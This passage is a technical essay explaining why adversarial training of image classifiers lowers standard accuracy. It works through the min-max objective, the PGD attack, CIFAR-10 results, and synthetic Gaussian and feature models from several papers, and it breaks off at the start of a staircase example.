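# Why adversarial training can lower standard accuracy: evidence from synthetic data

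## Adversarial training, its accuracy cost and the use of synthetic data

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, to resist small, deliberate changes to its inputs that would otherwise produce wrong answers. At each training step, an algorithm alters the inputs, within a fixed limit, to increase the model's loss as much as possible, and the model learns from the altered inputs. Without this training, such changes greatly reduce accuracy. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network to classify handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy, and a one-step attack on the pixels cut that to 6.4%.

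Adversarial training usually produces a model that is less accurate on unaltered inputs than one from standard training. Researchers disagree about the cause, which is hard to determine from photographs because nobody can write down the true relation between pixels and labels. Much of the evidence therefore comes from synthetic data, for which the researcher chooses the relation between inputs and labels in advance.

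### The training objective

Let $x$ be an input, $y$ its label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $L(\theta, x, y)$ the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Standard training aims for a low *standard risk*, the average loss over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

$$R_{\text{std}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right].$$

Adversarial training aims for a low *robust risk*, in which an attacker first adds the worst perturbation $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta$:

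$$\min_\theta R_{\text{rob}}(\theta), \qquad R_{\text{rob}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

This is the min-max objective. In practice an average over the training set stands in for the expectation.

Each risk has a corresponding accuracy. *Standard accuracy* is the share of fresh, unperturbed inputs that the model classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share that it still classifies correctly after the worst allowed perturbation of each input. Robust accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy, because the attacker may choose $\delta = 0$. The *accuracy cost* of adversarial training is standard accuracy after standard training minus standard accuracy after adversarial training, so it is negative when adversarial training gives the higher standard accuracy.

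For a neural network the inner maximisation has no closed solution. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point near $x$ and repeats the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right).$$

Each step moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ pulls the result back into the allowed set if it has left. The procedure is not guaranteed to find the true maximum. When the same researchers restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of five test images, the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that gradient-based attacks rarely do much better. Robust accuracy measured with PGD is still strictly an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

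The allowed set usually contains all perturbations up to a fixed size, the *attack budget* $\varepsilon$. The norm used to measure that size matters as much as the value of $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm limits the change in each coordinate to at most $\varepsilon$, while the $\ell_2$ norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation to at most $\varepsilon$.

A classifier adds up the four values of its input and answers $+1$ if the sum is positive. For the input $x = (0.6, 0.3, -0.2, 0.1)$, the sum is 0.8. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a budget of 0.25 can subtract 0.25 from every value, which gives $(0.35, 0.05, -0.45, -0.15)$ and a sum of $-0.2$, so the answer flips. An $\ell_2$ attacker with the same budget can make a change whose total Euclidean length is at most 0.25. The best such attack subtracts 0.125 from each value, which lowers the sum only to 0.3, so the answer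 stays $+1$. Flipping it would take an $\ell_2$ budget above 0.4.

The difference grows with the square root of the number of coordinates. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 pixel values. The usual $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, or about 0.031 when pixels run from 0 to 1. A perturbation that changes every value by this full amount has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, while a common $\ell_2$ budget is 0.5.

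### How large the cost is

The figures that set off much of the later theory appear in a workshop paper by Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*. They compare standard and adversarial training on CIFAR-10:

| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy, test set | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| Robust accuracy, test set | 3.5% | 45.8% |
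| Standard accuracy, training set | 100% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy, training set | not given | 100% |

The two standard test accuracies and the 45.8% match what Mądry and colleagues had reported for a wide residual network at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8. Adversarial training lowers standard accuracy by 7.9 percentage points. The error rate on ordinary test images rises from 4.8% to 12.7%, more than two and a half times the original rate.

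Newer methods have not removed the gap. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared each adversarially trained model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with a standard model. For 41 of the CIFAR-10 models at the same $\ell_\infty$ budget, there is a published standard accuracy for the same architecture. Those models score 7.92 points lower on average, with individual gaps between 2.18 and 15.76 points.

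The average is this close to the 2019 figure partly by luck, because it mixes many architectures and training methods. Bunzel also took the baselines from published numbers and model collections instead of retraining the standard models under matching conditions, and about a quarter of the leaderboard's models for this setting used extra training data. The average is therefore a rougher estimate of the accuracy loss than a comparison in which one laboratory trains the same network with and without adversarial training. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, where every model has an exact architectural match, the average gap is 8.52 points at half the CIFAR-10 perturbation budget. In the most favourable case, the adversarially trained model beats its baseline by 0.39 points.

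### Four possible sources

Adversarial training could lower standard accuracy because the standard and adversarial objectives favour different classifiers, because the model class contains no classifier that is both accurate and robust, because the training sample is too small, or because the optimisation fails. More than one of these causes can affect the same model.

Conflict between the objectives is the most fundamental of these explanations, because no amount of data would remove it. Stating it exactly requires two definitions. The *Bayes classifier* gives each input its most probable label, $\arg\max_y p(y \mid x)$, and so has the lowest possible standard error on that distribution. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) defines a perturbation from $x$ to $x'$ as *consistent* if it leaves the distribution of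 the label unchanged, so that $p(y \mid x') = p(y \mid x)$.

If every allowed perturbation is consistent, the standard and robust objectives cannot conflict in the *population limit* (unlimited training data). The 2019 paper gives the following argument. The Bayes classifier makes the same prediction for an input and all its allowed perturbations, so its robust error equals its standard error. Any other classifier has a robust error at least as large as its standard error, which is at least as large as that of the Bayes classifier. The Bayes classifier therefore minimises both errors. For classification error, the weaker condition that perturbations never change the most probable label is enough.

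Researchers disagree about whether real attack budgets meet this condition. Raghunathan and colleagues argue in the 2020 paper that they do by design, because researchers pick perturbations too small for people to notice, which makes a human a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) doubt the premise. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, they point out that models are more accurate than people on some benchmarks, and suggest that this may be because the models use brittle features that human vision is insensitive to. If so, a human-like classifier is robust but falls short of the best standard accuracy, and the human example is weaker evidence that attack budgets meet the condition. The dispute cannot be settled directly, because nobody can compute $p(y \mid x)$ for a photograph.

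Even where an accurate and robust classifier exists, the chosen family of models may not include it. For example, a straight line may separate two groups of points while no straight line separates the small squares around them that an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can reach. In an extreme case, Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks on PGD perturbations, and the networks assigned every image to one class, even though the same networks could learn to classify accurately with standard training.

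With too little data, adversarial training may produce a worse classifier than standard training, even though both would produce the same one in the population limit. Fitting the perturbed copies of a few training points constrains the function near those points and can make it less accurate elsewhere. In the 2020 paper, Raghunathan and colleagues report that the gap in standard error on CIFAR-10 shrinks as the labelled training set grows, as this explanation predicts. However, Tsipras and colleagues, training against $\ell_2$ attacks, found that adversarial training improved standard accuracy at small sample sizes and reduced it at larger ones.

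Optimisation fails when a better solution exists but the training algorithm does not find it. This has led to at least one mistaken report that adversarial training lowers accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues reported a drop in standard accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, which Raghunathan and colleagues traced in their 2019 paper to a model that had not converged. With a different random initialisation, the drop disappeared at the same level of robust accuracy, while standard training was unaffected by the change.

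Another optimisation failure, catastrophic overfitting, occurs when a model being trained against one-step attacks suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step ones. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SORA* that this does not reduce accuracy on clean inputs. It therefore cannot explain the results in the CIFAR-10 table, where robust accuracy rose and standard accuracy fell.

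The perfect training accuracies in that table rule out the simplest optimisation failure, in which the model never fits its training data. They also rule out a network too small to fit the training images together with the perturbations that PGD finds. However, many functions may fit the training set, and the optimiser could still select one that does badly on new images.

The perfect training scores are also weak evidence that the network family contains a function that is accurate and robust on the whole distribution. The 2019 paper takes them to suggest that such a function exists, but large networks can also fit random labels perfectly, as the 2020 paper notes.

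The objectives can also conflict when the training set passes the test. Suppose $x$ is uniform between $-1$ and $1$, the label is the sign of $x$, and the perturbation budget is 0.1. One input in ten lies within 0.1 of zero, so no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 90%. But a training sample of ten points has none in that strip about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$), and then the threshold at zero has 100% standard and robust accuracy on the training set. Similarly, the objectives can conflict on image data even if the training images happen to lie far apart.

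### What synthetic data adds

In a synthetic problem, the researcher specifies the distribution of the input $x$ and the label $y$, and therefore knows which directions in input space carry information about the label (the *signal directions*) and which carry none (the *nuisance directions*). The researcher can also compute the Bayes classifier, which has the best possible accuracy, and use it to measure how far a trained model falls short and identify the direction in which it went wrong.

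The third is control over the suspected causes. If one is removed and standard accuracy still drops, the remaining drop has another cause. A convex training problem, in which every local minimum is a global one, rules out optimisation failure, which is why Raghunathan and colleagues used one in their 2019 example. Including the true function in the model class rules out an overly restricted class. Deriving the population limit mathematically removes sampling error, and defining the perturbations to be consistent removes the conflict between objectives.

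The simplest case is a mixture of two Gaussian clouds:

$$x = y\mu + z, \qquad y = \pm 1 \text{ with equal probability}, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The label decides whether the cloud has its centre at $\mu$ or at $-\mu$, and the noise $z$ has the same spread in all directions. Dividing the density of one cloud by that of the other gives the odds of the two labels,

$$\frac{p(y=+1 \mid x)}{p(y=-1 \mid x)} = \exp\left(\frac{2\,\mu^\top x}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

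so the Bayes classifier is $\mathrm{sign}(\mu^\top x)$. For any linear classifier $\mathrm{sign}(w^\top x)$, the quantity $y\,w^\top x$ is Gaussian with mean $w^\top\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|_2$. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, the standard accuracy is therefore

$$\Phi\left(\frac{w^\top \mu}{\sigma\,\|w\|_2}\right).$$

Let $\sigma = 1$ and $\mu = (1.5, 0.8, 0)$. The first coordinate carries a strong signal, the second a weaker one, and the third only noise.

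| Weights $w$ | $w^\top\mu / \lVert w\rVert_2$ | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $(1.5, 0.8, 0)$, the Bayes classifier | 1.70 | 95.5% |
| $(1, 0, 0)$, weaker signal ignored | 1.50 | 93.3% |
| $(1, 1, 1)$, equal weight on everything | 1.33 | 90.8% |

One model loses 2.2 points of accuracy because it drops a useful coordinate, and another loses 4.7 because it puts weight on noise. On CIFAR-10, both would show only a lower test score, but with synthetic data one can see the cause in the weights.

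Tsipras and colleagues use a synthetic task in which most of the inputs are $d$ Gaussian coordinates, each with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $y$ is the label. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d} = 0.03$, a single coordinate predicts the label correctly only 51.2% of the time, but the average of all of them does so 99.87% of the time.

In the mixture, the odds depend on $x$ only through $\mu^\top x$, so a perturbation is consistent only if it leaves $\mu^\top x$ unchanged, as one along a nuisance direction does. In the three-coordinate example, the input $(0.2, 0.1, 0)$ has label $+1$ with probability 0.68. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a budget of 0.25 can move it to $(-0.05, -0.15, 0)$, where the probability is 0.40 and the Bayes classifier gives the opposite answer. About 6.6% of inputs are close enough to the boundary for the attacker to change the classifier's answer in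 this way. A design with consistent perturbations has to prevent moves between inputs with different label probabilities, for instance by placing the inputs in separate groups, each with a single label distribution, and letting the attacker move a point only within its own group.

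## Costs that remain with unlimited data: signal directions lose weight

With unlimited training data and a model class that includes the Bayes classifier, adversarial training can lower standard accuracy only if some allowed perturbations change which label is most probable. The synthetic problems below allow such perturbations. Their inputs carry information about the label in several directions, and an attacker can reverse some of these with smaller perturbations than others. The Bayes classifier weights each direction by the evidence it carries. Adversarial training reduces the weight on the directions that are easier to reverse, sometimes to zero, so the model uses less of that evidence on ordinary inputs too.

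### One strong feature and many weak ones

The many weak Gaussian coordinates in the task of Tsipras and colleagues come with one strong feature, $x_1$, which matches the label with probability $p$:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}, \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

With $d = 900$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $p = 0.95$, the strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy, and a single weak feature gives 54%. But the average of the 900 weak features has mean $0.1y$ and standard deviation $1/30$, so its sign matches the label with probability $\Phi(3)$, or 99.9%. The Bayes classifier combines all the features, with most of the weight on the weak ones, and reaches 99.95%.

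An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can shift every coordinate at once, up to a fixed budget. With a budget of 0.2, the strong feature falls from 1 to 0.8 at worst and keeps its sign. But subtracting $0.2y$ from each weak feature reverses the sign of its mean, from $0.1y$ to $-0.1y$.

| $\ell_\infty$ budget | Accuracy from averaging the weak features | Accuracy from the strong feature alone |
|---|---|---|
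| 0 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.05 | 93.3% | 95% |
| 0.10 | 50.0% | 95% |
| 0.20 | 0.1% | 95% |

A shift of 0.2 is small in any single coordinate, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Over the 900 weak coordinates, though, it has a Euclidean length of $0.2 \times 30 = 6$. This equals the distance between the two class centres in those coordinates, so the attack can move an input from one class centre to the other.

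Combining the features more cleverly does not help. Theorem 2.1 of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, linear or not: if its standard accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, its robust accuracy at a budget of $2\eta$ or more is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$, this bound is $19\delta$. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy the bound is also 95%, and the classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

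The proof uses one attack, which subtracts $2\eta y$ from every weak feature and so gives them the distribution they have under the opposite label. Let $\alpha$ be the classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs whose strong feature matches the label, and $\beta$ its error rate on ordinary inputs whose strong feature does not. The standard error is $p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$.

Under the attack, the strong feature is right with probability $p$, and the attacked input is then indistinguishable from an ordinary input of the opposite class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier predicts the true label only if it would misclassify that ordinary input, which happens with probability $\beta$. With probability $1-p$, the strong feature is wrong and agrees with the altered weak features, and by the same reasoning the classifier is right with probability $\alpha$. Robust accuracy is therefore at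 most $p\beta + (1-p)\alpha$. Because $p \geq 1/2$, this bound is at most $p/(1-p)$ times the standard error.

To stay accurate under the attack, a classifier must follow the strong feature whenever the weak features disagree with it. On ordinary inputs this is nearly always a mistake, because the weak features are right far more often.

Theorem 2.1 limits what any classifier can achieve, while Theorem 2.2 describes the classifier that training produces for a soft-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier trained on the hinge loss $\max(0, 1 - y\,w^\top x)$ plus a penalty on the length of $w$. If $\eta \geq 4/\sqrt{d}$ and $p \leq 0.975$, standard training on the full distribution gives more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy at a budget of $2\eta$. Adversarial training gives a classifier that uses only $x_1$, with standard and robust accuracy both equal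 to $p$.

In the worked case, $\eta = 0.1$ is slightly below the $4/\sqrt{900} \approx 0.133$ that the theorem's first condition requires; with 1,600 weak features instead of 900, it would be large enough. Only the half of the theorem about standard training needs this condition. In adversarial training, the attacker lowers the margin $y\,w^\top x$ by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$. A weak feature with weight $w_i > 0$ adds $w_i\eta$ to the margin on average, but the attacker subtracts $w_i\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon > \eta$, the feature lowers the average margin and also adds noise, so setting its weight to zero reduces the loss. This holds for any number of weak features. Adversarial training with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ therefore still gives 95% standard accuracy in the worked case, a drop of about 5 points that more data would not reduce.

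### Noise that differs between directions

In that task a feature either survives adversarial training or disappears. A Gaussian mixture gives a more gradual version. As before, let $x = y\mu + z$ with equally likely labels, but let the noise $z$ have a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, so that some directions are noisier than others. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the margin $y\,w^\top x$ is Gaussian with mean $w^\top\mu$ and variance $w^\top\Sigma w$. An $\ell_2$ attacker does the most damage by pushing directly against $w$, which lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$. The robust accuracy is therefore

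$$\Phi\left(\frac{w^\top\mu - \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right).$$

Multiplying $w$ by a positive constant changes nothing, so one can hold the denominator fixed and maximise the numerator. At the maximum, the gradient of the numerator is a multiple of $\Sigma w$, and rescaling $w$ makes that multiple equal to 1:

$$\mu - \varepsilon\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert_2} = \Sigma w.$$

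Writing $\tau = \varepsilon/\lVert w\rVert_2$ and collecting terms gives

$$w = (\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu, \qquad \text{where } \tau \text{ solves } \tau\,\lVert(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu\rVert_2 = \varepsilon.$$

With no attacker, $\tau = 0$ and the weights are $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, which give the Bayes classifier. As the budget grows towards $\lVert\mu\rVert_2$, where the attacker can cancel the signal completely, $\tau$ grows without limit.

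If $\Sigma$ is diagonal with variances $\sigma_i^2$, the weight on coordinate $i$ changes from $\mu_i/\sigma_i^2$ to $\mu_i/(\sigma_i^2+\tau)$. The robust classifier is the one that would be best for ordinary inputs if every direction had extra noise of variance $\tau$. The added variance can remove most of the weight from a direction with very little noise, but it hardly changes the weight on a direction that is already noisy.

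The figures in this example are calculated from these formulas, not taken from an experiment. Let $\mu = (1, 0.2)$ and $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.01)$. The second coordinate has a smaller signal but much less noise, so it predicts the label with 97.7% accuracy on its own, compared with 84.1% for the first. The Bayes classifier gives the second coordinate 20 times as much weight as the first.

| $\ell_2$ budget | $\tau$ | $w_2/w_1$ for the best robust classifier | Its standard accuracy | Its robust accuracy | Robust accuracy of the Bayes classifier |
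|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 0.100 | 0.01 | 10.1 | 98.3% | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| 0.203 | 0.1 | 2 | 91.5% | 82.3% | 66.1% |
| 0.538 | 1 | 0.4 | 86.0% | 69.2% | 0.5% |

A budget of 0.203 is just enough for the attacker to erase the 0.2 signal in the second coordinate. At this budget, the best robust classifier loses 7.2 points of standard accuracy and gains 16 points of robust accuracy. At half the budget, standard accuracy falls by only 0.4 points. This loss grows slowly at first because a small tilt away from the best direction has only a second-order effect on accuracy.

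*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) gives a short proof that no curved boundary can do better than the best of these linear ones, and credits the result to earlier work. An attacker who always adds $-y\tau w$, which has length exactly $\varepsilon$, moves the class centres from $\pm\mu$ to $\pm(\mu - \tau w) = \pm\Sigma w$. The Bayes classifier for the moved clouds has weights $\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma w = w$, so it is the robust classifier itself. No classifier can do better against this attack, and the robust classifier does at least as well against every other allowed attack.

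In practice, adversarial training minimises a smooth loss, such as the logistic loss, rather than the error rate. With unlimited data, minimising either one gives weights in the same direction. The attacked margin is Gaussian, and for a given spread, the expected value of a decreasing loss is lowest when the mean margin is highest. The weights above give the highest ratio of mean to spread, so the choice of loss affects only their overall scale.

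### Equal noise and the transformer theorem

If the noise has the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, then $(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu = \mu/(\sigma^2+\tau)$, which points the same way as $\mu/\sigma^2$. The best robust classifier is therefore the Bayes classifier, and it loses no standard accuracy at any $\ell_2$ budget below $\lVert\mu\rVert_2$. The attacker can still reduce robust accuracy by pushing inputs near the boundary across it. So perturbations that change the most probable label are necessary, but not sufficient, to lower standard accuracy in the population limit. The attack must also make some signal directions less valuable relative to others.

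Kumano turns this into an exact condition for a linear transformer, a simplified version of the neural network behind current language models. The model receives a set of labelled examples and one unlabelled input, and predicts that input's label without changing its parameters, which is called in-context learning. Kumano trains it on many Gaussian-mixture tasks that share the same $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ but rotate the input space differently, so the right weights vary from task to task. The attacker may alter only the unlabelled input.

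Let $r$ be the number of distinct noise variances among the directions that contain some of $\mu$, measured along the principal axes of the noise. Theorem E.1 covers the limit of unlimited tasks and unlimited examples per task, with an $\ell_2$ budget below $\lVert\mu\rVert_2$ and at least $r$ layers in the transformer. After adversarial training, the standard error exceeds the Bayes error by

- zero, if $r = 1$ or the budget is zero;
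- a strictly positive constant, if $r \geq 2$ and the budget is positive.

The last step of the proof compares $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ with $(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$. Along an axis with noise variance $\lambda$, the second vector is $\lambda/(\lambda+\tau)$ times the first. The two vectors are parallel only if this factor is the same on every axis that carries signal, so they are not parallel if $\lambda$ differs between any two of those axes. The paper dates from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to examine it, but this step is easy to check by hand.

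The theorem guarantees a loss but does not give its size, and the table above shows that it can be under half a point. Kumano's simulations show a larger loss. They use 100-dimensional inputs in which ten directions carry signal, each with a different noise variance, and a total $\ell_2$ budget of 0.8. With 1,000 labelled examples per task, standard training gave 98.4% standard accuracy and adversarial training gave 94.0%, averaged over five runs. Robust accuracy rose from 45.1% to 77.6%.

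Putting the simulation's $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ into the formulas above gives a limit on standard accuracy of about 99.3% for standard training and 94.3% for adversarial training. The adversarially trained model is within half a percentage point of its limit, and the tilt accounts for nearly all of the lost accuracy. With ten examples per task, both kinds of training gave about 85%, so adversarial training lowers accuracy only once there are enough examples to learn the better direction.

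### Unequal class sizes

Even with equal noise, the best $\ell_2$-robust classifier loses some standard accuracy if one class is more common than the other. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for two Gaussian classes with equal noise, the best robust classifier is the Bayes classifier when the classes are equally common. When they are not, no classifier minimises both standard and robust error, whatever the training method, amount of data or model class.

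One dimension is enough to see why. Let the class centres be at $+m$ and $-m$, let the noise variance be $\sigma^2$, and let a fraction $\pi$ of the inputs belong to the positive class. The Bayes classifier answers $+1$ above the threshold

$$c = -\frac{\sigma^2}{2m}\,\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ moves every input towards the boundary, which is equivalent to moving the centres to $\pm(m-\varepsilon)$. The same formula therefore gives the best robust threshold, with $m-\varepsilon$ in place of $m$. Because the centres are closer, the input is less informative, so the class frequencies matter more and the boundary moves further towards the rarer class.

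For example, let $m = \sigma = 1$ and $\pi = 0.8$. At a budget of 0.5, adversarial training moves the threshold from $-0.69$ to $-1.39$. Robust accuracy rises from 79.2% to 81.4%, but standard accuracy falls from 88.8% to 86.3%. The loss comes entirely from the rarer class, where accuracy drops from 62% to 35%, while accuracy on the common class improves.

With three classes, the change can be more drastic. Dobriban and colleagues place three Gaussian classes on a line, with 35% of the data in each outer class and 30% in the middle one. The Bayes classifier predicts the middle class on an interval. In their example, a classifier that never predicts the middle class has a lower robust error, because an attacker can push inputs across both edges of an interval. They also find that a small change in the problem can abruptly change the form of the best robust classifier, which does not happen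 with two classes.

### Soft-thresholding under an $\ell_\infty$ budget

Go back to two equally common classes with the same noise variance in every direction, and replace the $\ell_2$ attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ one. The attack now lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$. Repeating the derivation gives the condition $\mu_i - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i) = \sigma^2 w_i$ for every coordinate whose weight is not zero. A coordinate with $|\mu_i| \leq \varepsilon$ cannot satisfy it and gets no weight. Up to scale, the best robust linear classifier is

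$$w_i = \mathrm{sign}(\mu_i)\,\max(|\mu_i| - \varepsilon,\, 0).$$

Statisticians call this operation soft-thresholding. It moves every signal towards zero by $\varepsilon$ and sets to zero any that would cross it. Dobriban and colleagues derive it for Gaussian classes and note that it agrees with the result of Tsipras and colleagues. In the worked case above, the weak features have a mean of 0.1, so a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.2$ removes all 900.

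Adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget can therefore lower standard accuracy even when the noise is equal in every coordinate. With $\mu = (1.5, 0.8, 0)$ and unit noise, the Bayes classifier has 95.5% standard accuracy. A budget of 0.25 changes the weights to $(1.25, 0.55, 0)$, which is nearly the same direction, so accuracy falls by less than 0.1 percentage points. A budget of 0.8 sets the second weight to zero, and accuracy falls to 93.3%.

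Unequal noise increases the loss of accuracy. For a diagonal $\Sigma$, the formula also divides by $\sigma_i^2$, but the deletion rule still ignores how reliable a coordinate is. In the earlier example with $\mu = (1, 0.2)$ and $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.01)$, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2 deletes the second coordinate, which is the better predictor. Standard accuracy falls from 98.7% to 84.1%, about twice the loss from an $\ell_2$ budget of nearly the same size.

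Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a linear classifier that separates handwritten fives from sevens. After standard training, even pixels very weakly correlated with the label had some weight. After adversarial training at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2, pixels below a certain correlation had no weight. Standard accuracy on the training images fell from 98.4% to 94.1%. The test accuracies reported for the adversarially trained classifier, 70.05% standard and 74.65% robust, cannot both be right, because robust accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy, so the pattern in the weights is better evidence than the size of the drop.

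### The block feature model

The mixtures above tie the strength of a signal to the distance between two class centres. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024; AISTATS 2025) instead draws all inputs from a single Gaussian cloud centred at zero. The label $y$ is the sign of $\theta_0^\top x$, possibly with noise, where $\theta_0$ is a fixed weight vector called the teacher. The $d$ coordinates are divided into blocks, each with its own variance, typical teacher weight and exposure to attack. The designer can also choose how strongly training defends each block, so the attack during training need not match the attack at test time.

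Two measures describe the features. *Usefulness* is the average agreement between the label and the teacher's score, and *robustness* is what remains of it after the worst allowed attack:

$$\mathcal{U} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[y\,\theta_0^\top x\right], \qquad \mathcal{R} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta}\, y\,\theta_0^\top (x+\delta)\right].$$

Both also apply to a single block, with the sum restricted to its coordinates.

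Two coordinates can be equally useful but differ in robustness. Suppose there are only two coordinates and no label noise. The first has variance 4 and teacher weight 1, and the second has variance 1 and teacher weight 2. They contribute equally to the label, and each has a usefulness of 0.80. An $\ell_2$ attack with a budget of 0.5 changes the teacher's score by 0.5 when applied to the first coordinate and by 1 when applied to the second. The first coordinate has a robustness of 0.44, and the second has 0.09. The second is useful but fragile because the teacher gives small differences in it a large weight, much as the Bayes classifier did with the low-noise coordinate in the mixture.

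Tanner and colleagues calculate the exact errors of linear classifiers as the number of samples $n$ and the dimension $d$ grow together, with the ratio $\alpha = n/d$ measuring sample size. Their Proposition 4.1 covers data with only one block, where all features are alike and adversarial training cannot gain robustness by shifting weight from some to others. In this case, the difference in standard error between adversarial and standard training is at most a constant divided by $\alpha$, so it vanishes as data accumulate. The same holds for the difference in robust error. This result corresponds to the case $r = 1$ in Kumano's theorem.

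The cost persists when there are two blocks of features with different robustness. Proposition 4.2 considers a small shift of defence from the robust block to the fragile one, starting from some division between them, while the test attack treats both alike. This shift raises the standard error but reduces the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and that lie within the attacker's reach. The total robust error falls only under a further condition on the attack budget, which always holds when the budget is small enough. Under a strong attack, defending the fragile features more can therefore lower robust accuracy as well as standard accuracy.

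Some directions, however, can be defended without lowering standard accuracy. Tanner and colleagues compare attacks concentrated on directions that are, on average, orthogonal to the teacher with attacks concentrated along the teacher. A strong enough defence neutralises the orthogonal attacks, reducing the robust error to the standard error. Weight on those directions doesn't help the classifier, and any weight it learns there from a finite sample only makes it easier to attack. For attacks along the teacher, robust error is lowest at an intermediate training budget, which the model's designer has to find by tuning.

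The directions that are free in this sense are easy to misjudge, because the vector that corresponds to the teacher in a Gaussian mixture is $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, not $\mu$. Suppose that $\mu = (1, 0)$ and that both coordinates have unit noise with a correlation of 0.9. The second coordinate carries no information about the label by itself, but the Bayes classifier gives it a weight of $-0.9$ for every $1$ on the first because it reveals most of the noise in the first. Using the second coordinate raises standard accuracy from 84.1% to 98.9%. The principal variances of the noise are 1.9 and 0.1, and $\mu$ has a component along both principal axes, so $r = 2$ and adversarial training lowers standard accuracy.

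### Attacks that overturn the evidence

An obvious objection to these models is that the attack changes the evidence about the label, rather than only exploiting a flaw in the classifier. In the worked case with 900 weak features, a typical input whose strong feature is correct has odds of more than a billion to one in favour of the true label. After the attack on the weak features, the odds are more than three million to one against it. Someone who knew the distribution exactly but saw only the altered input would confidently choose the wrong label. On this view, the loss of standard accuracy is built into the problem, because the robust objective requires the original label even though the evidence now favours the other class.

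The objection describes the mathematics correctly. With unlimited data, adversarial training lowers standard accuracy in these models only because some perturbations change the most probable label, so the models cannot show that it lowers accuracy on photographs for the same reason. They show what happens if photographs contain predictive features that the attack budget is large enough to reverse. Raghunathan and colleagues deny that the usual budgets are that large.

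Tsipras and colleagues anticipate the appeal to human vision and make two replies. In one, they suggest that models outscore people on some benchmarks by using brittle features. If so, these features carry real evidence about the label that an imperceptible change can reverse, as in the synthetic task. The gap between human and model scores only weakly supports this suggestion. People may also score lower because the images are small and blurred or the categories are unfamiliar.

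Their other reply is that even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for some benchmark, current models may still get their accuracy from non-robust features. Adversarial training would then lower their accuracy by stopping them from using those features. This is plausible, but they concede the main point of the objection. In the synthetic task, Theorem 2.1 rules out any classifier that is both highly accurate and robust. If one does exist for images and adversarial training fails to find it, the cause must be the training data, the model class or the optimisation rather than a conflict between the two objectives.

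## Costs from limited data: fitting perturbations with the wrong function

On a small training sample, adversarial training can lower standard accuracy even when every perturbation is consistent and the model class contains the true function. Many functions fit a few training points, and the training method selects one of them, usually one that is smooth or has small weights. Adversarial training adds perturbed points, which can change the selected function to one that is less accurate overall, even though the added points have correct labels.

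### The staircase problem

In their 2019 paper, Raghunathan and colleagues build a regression problem with a single input $x$. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers from 0 to $s-1$. A small fraction $\delta$ of them lie a distance $\varepsilon < 1/2$ to the left or right of a whole number. The label is

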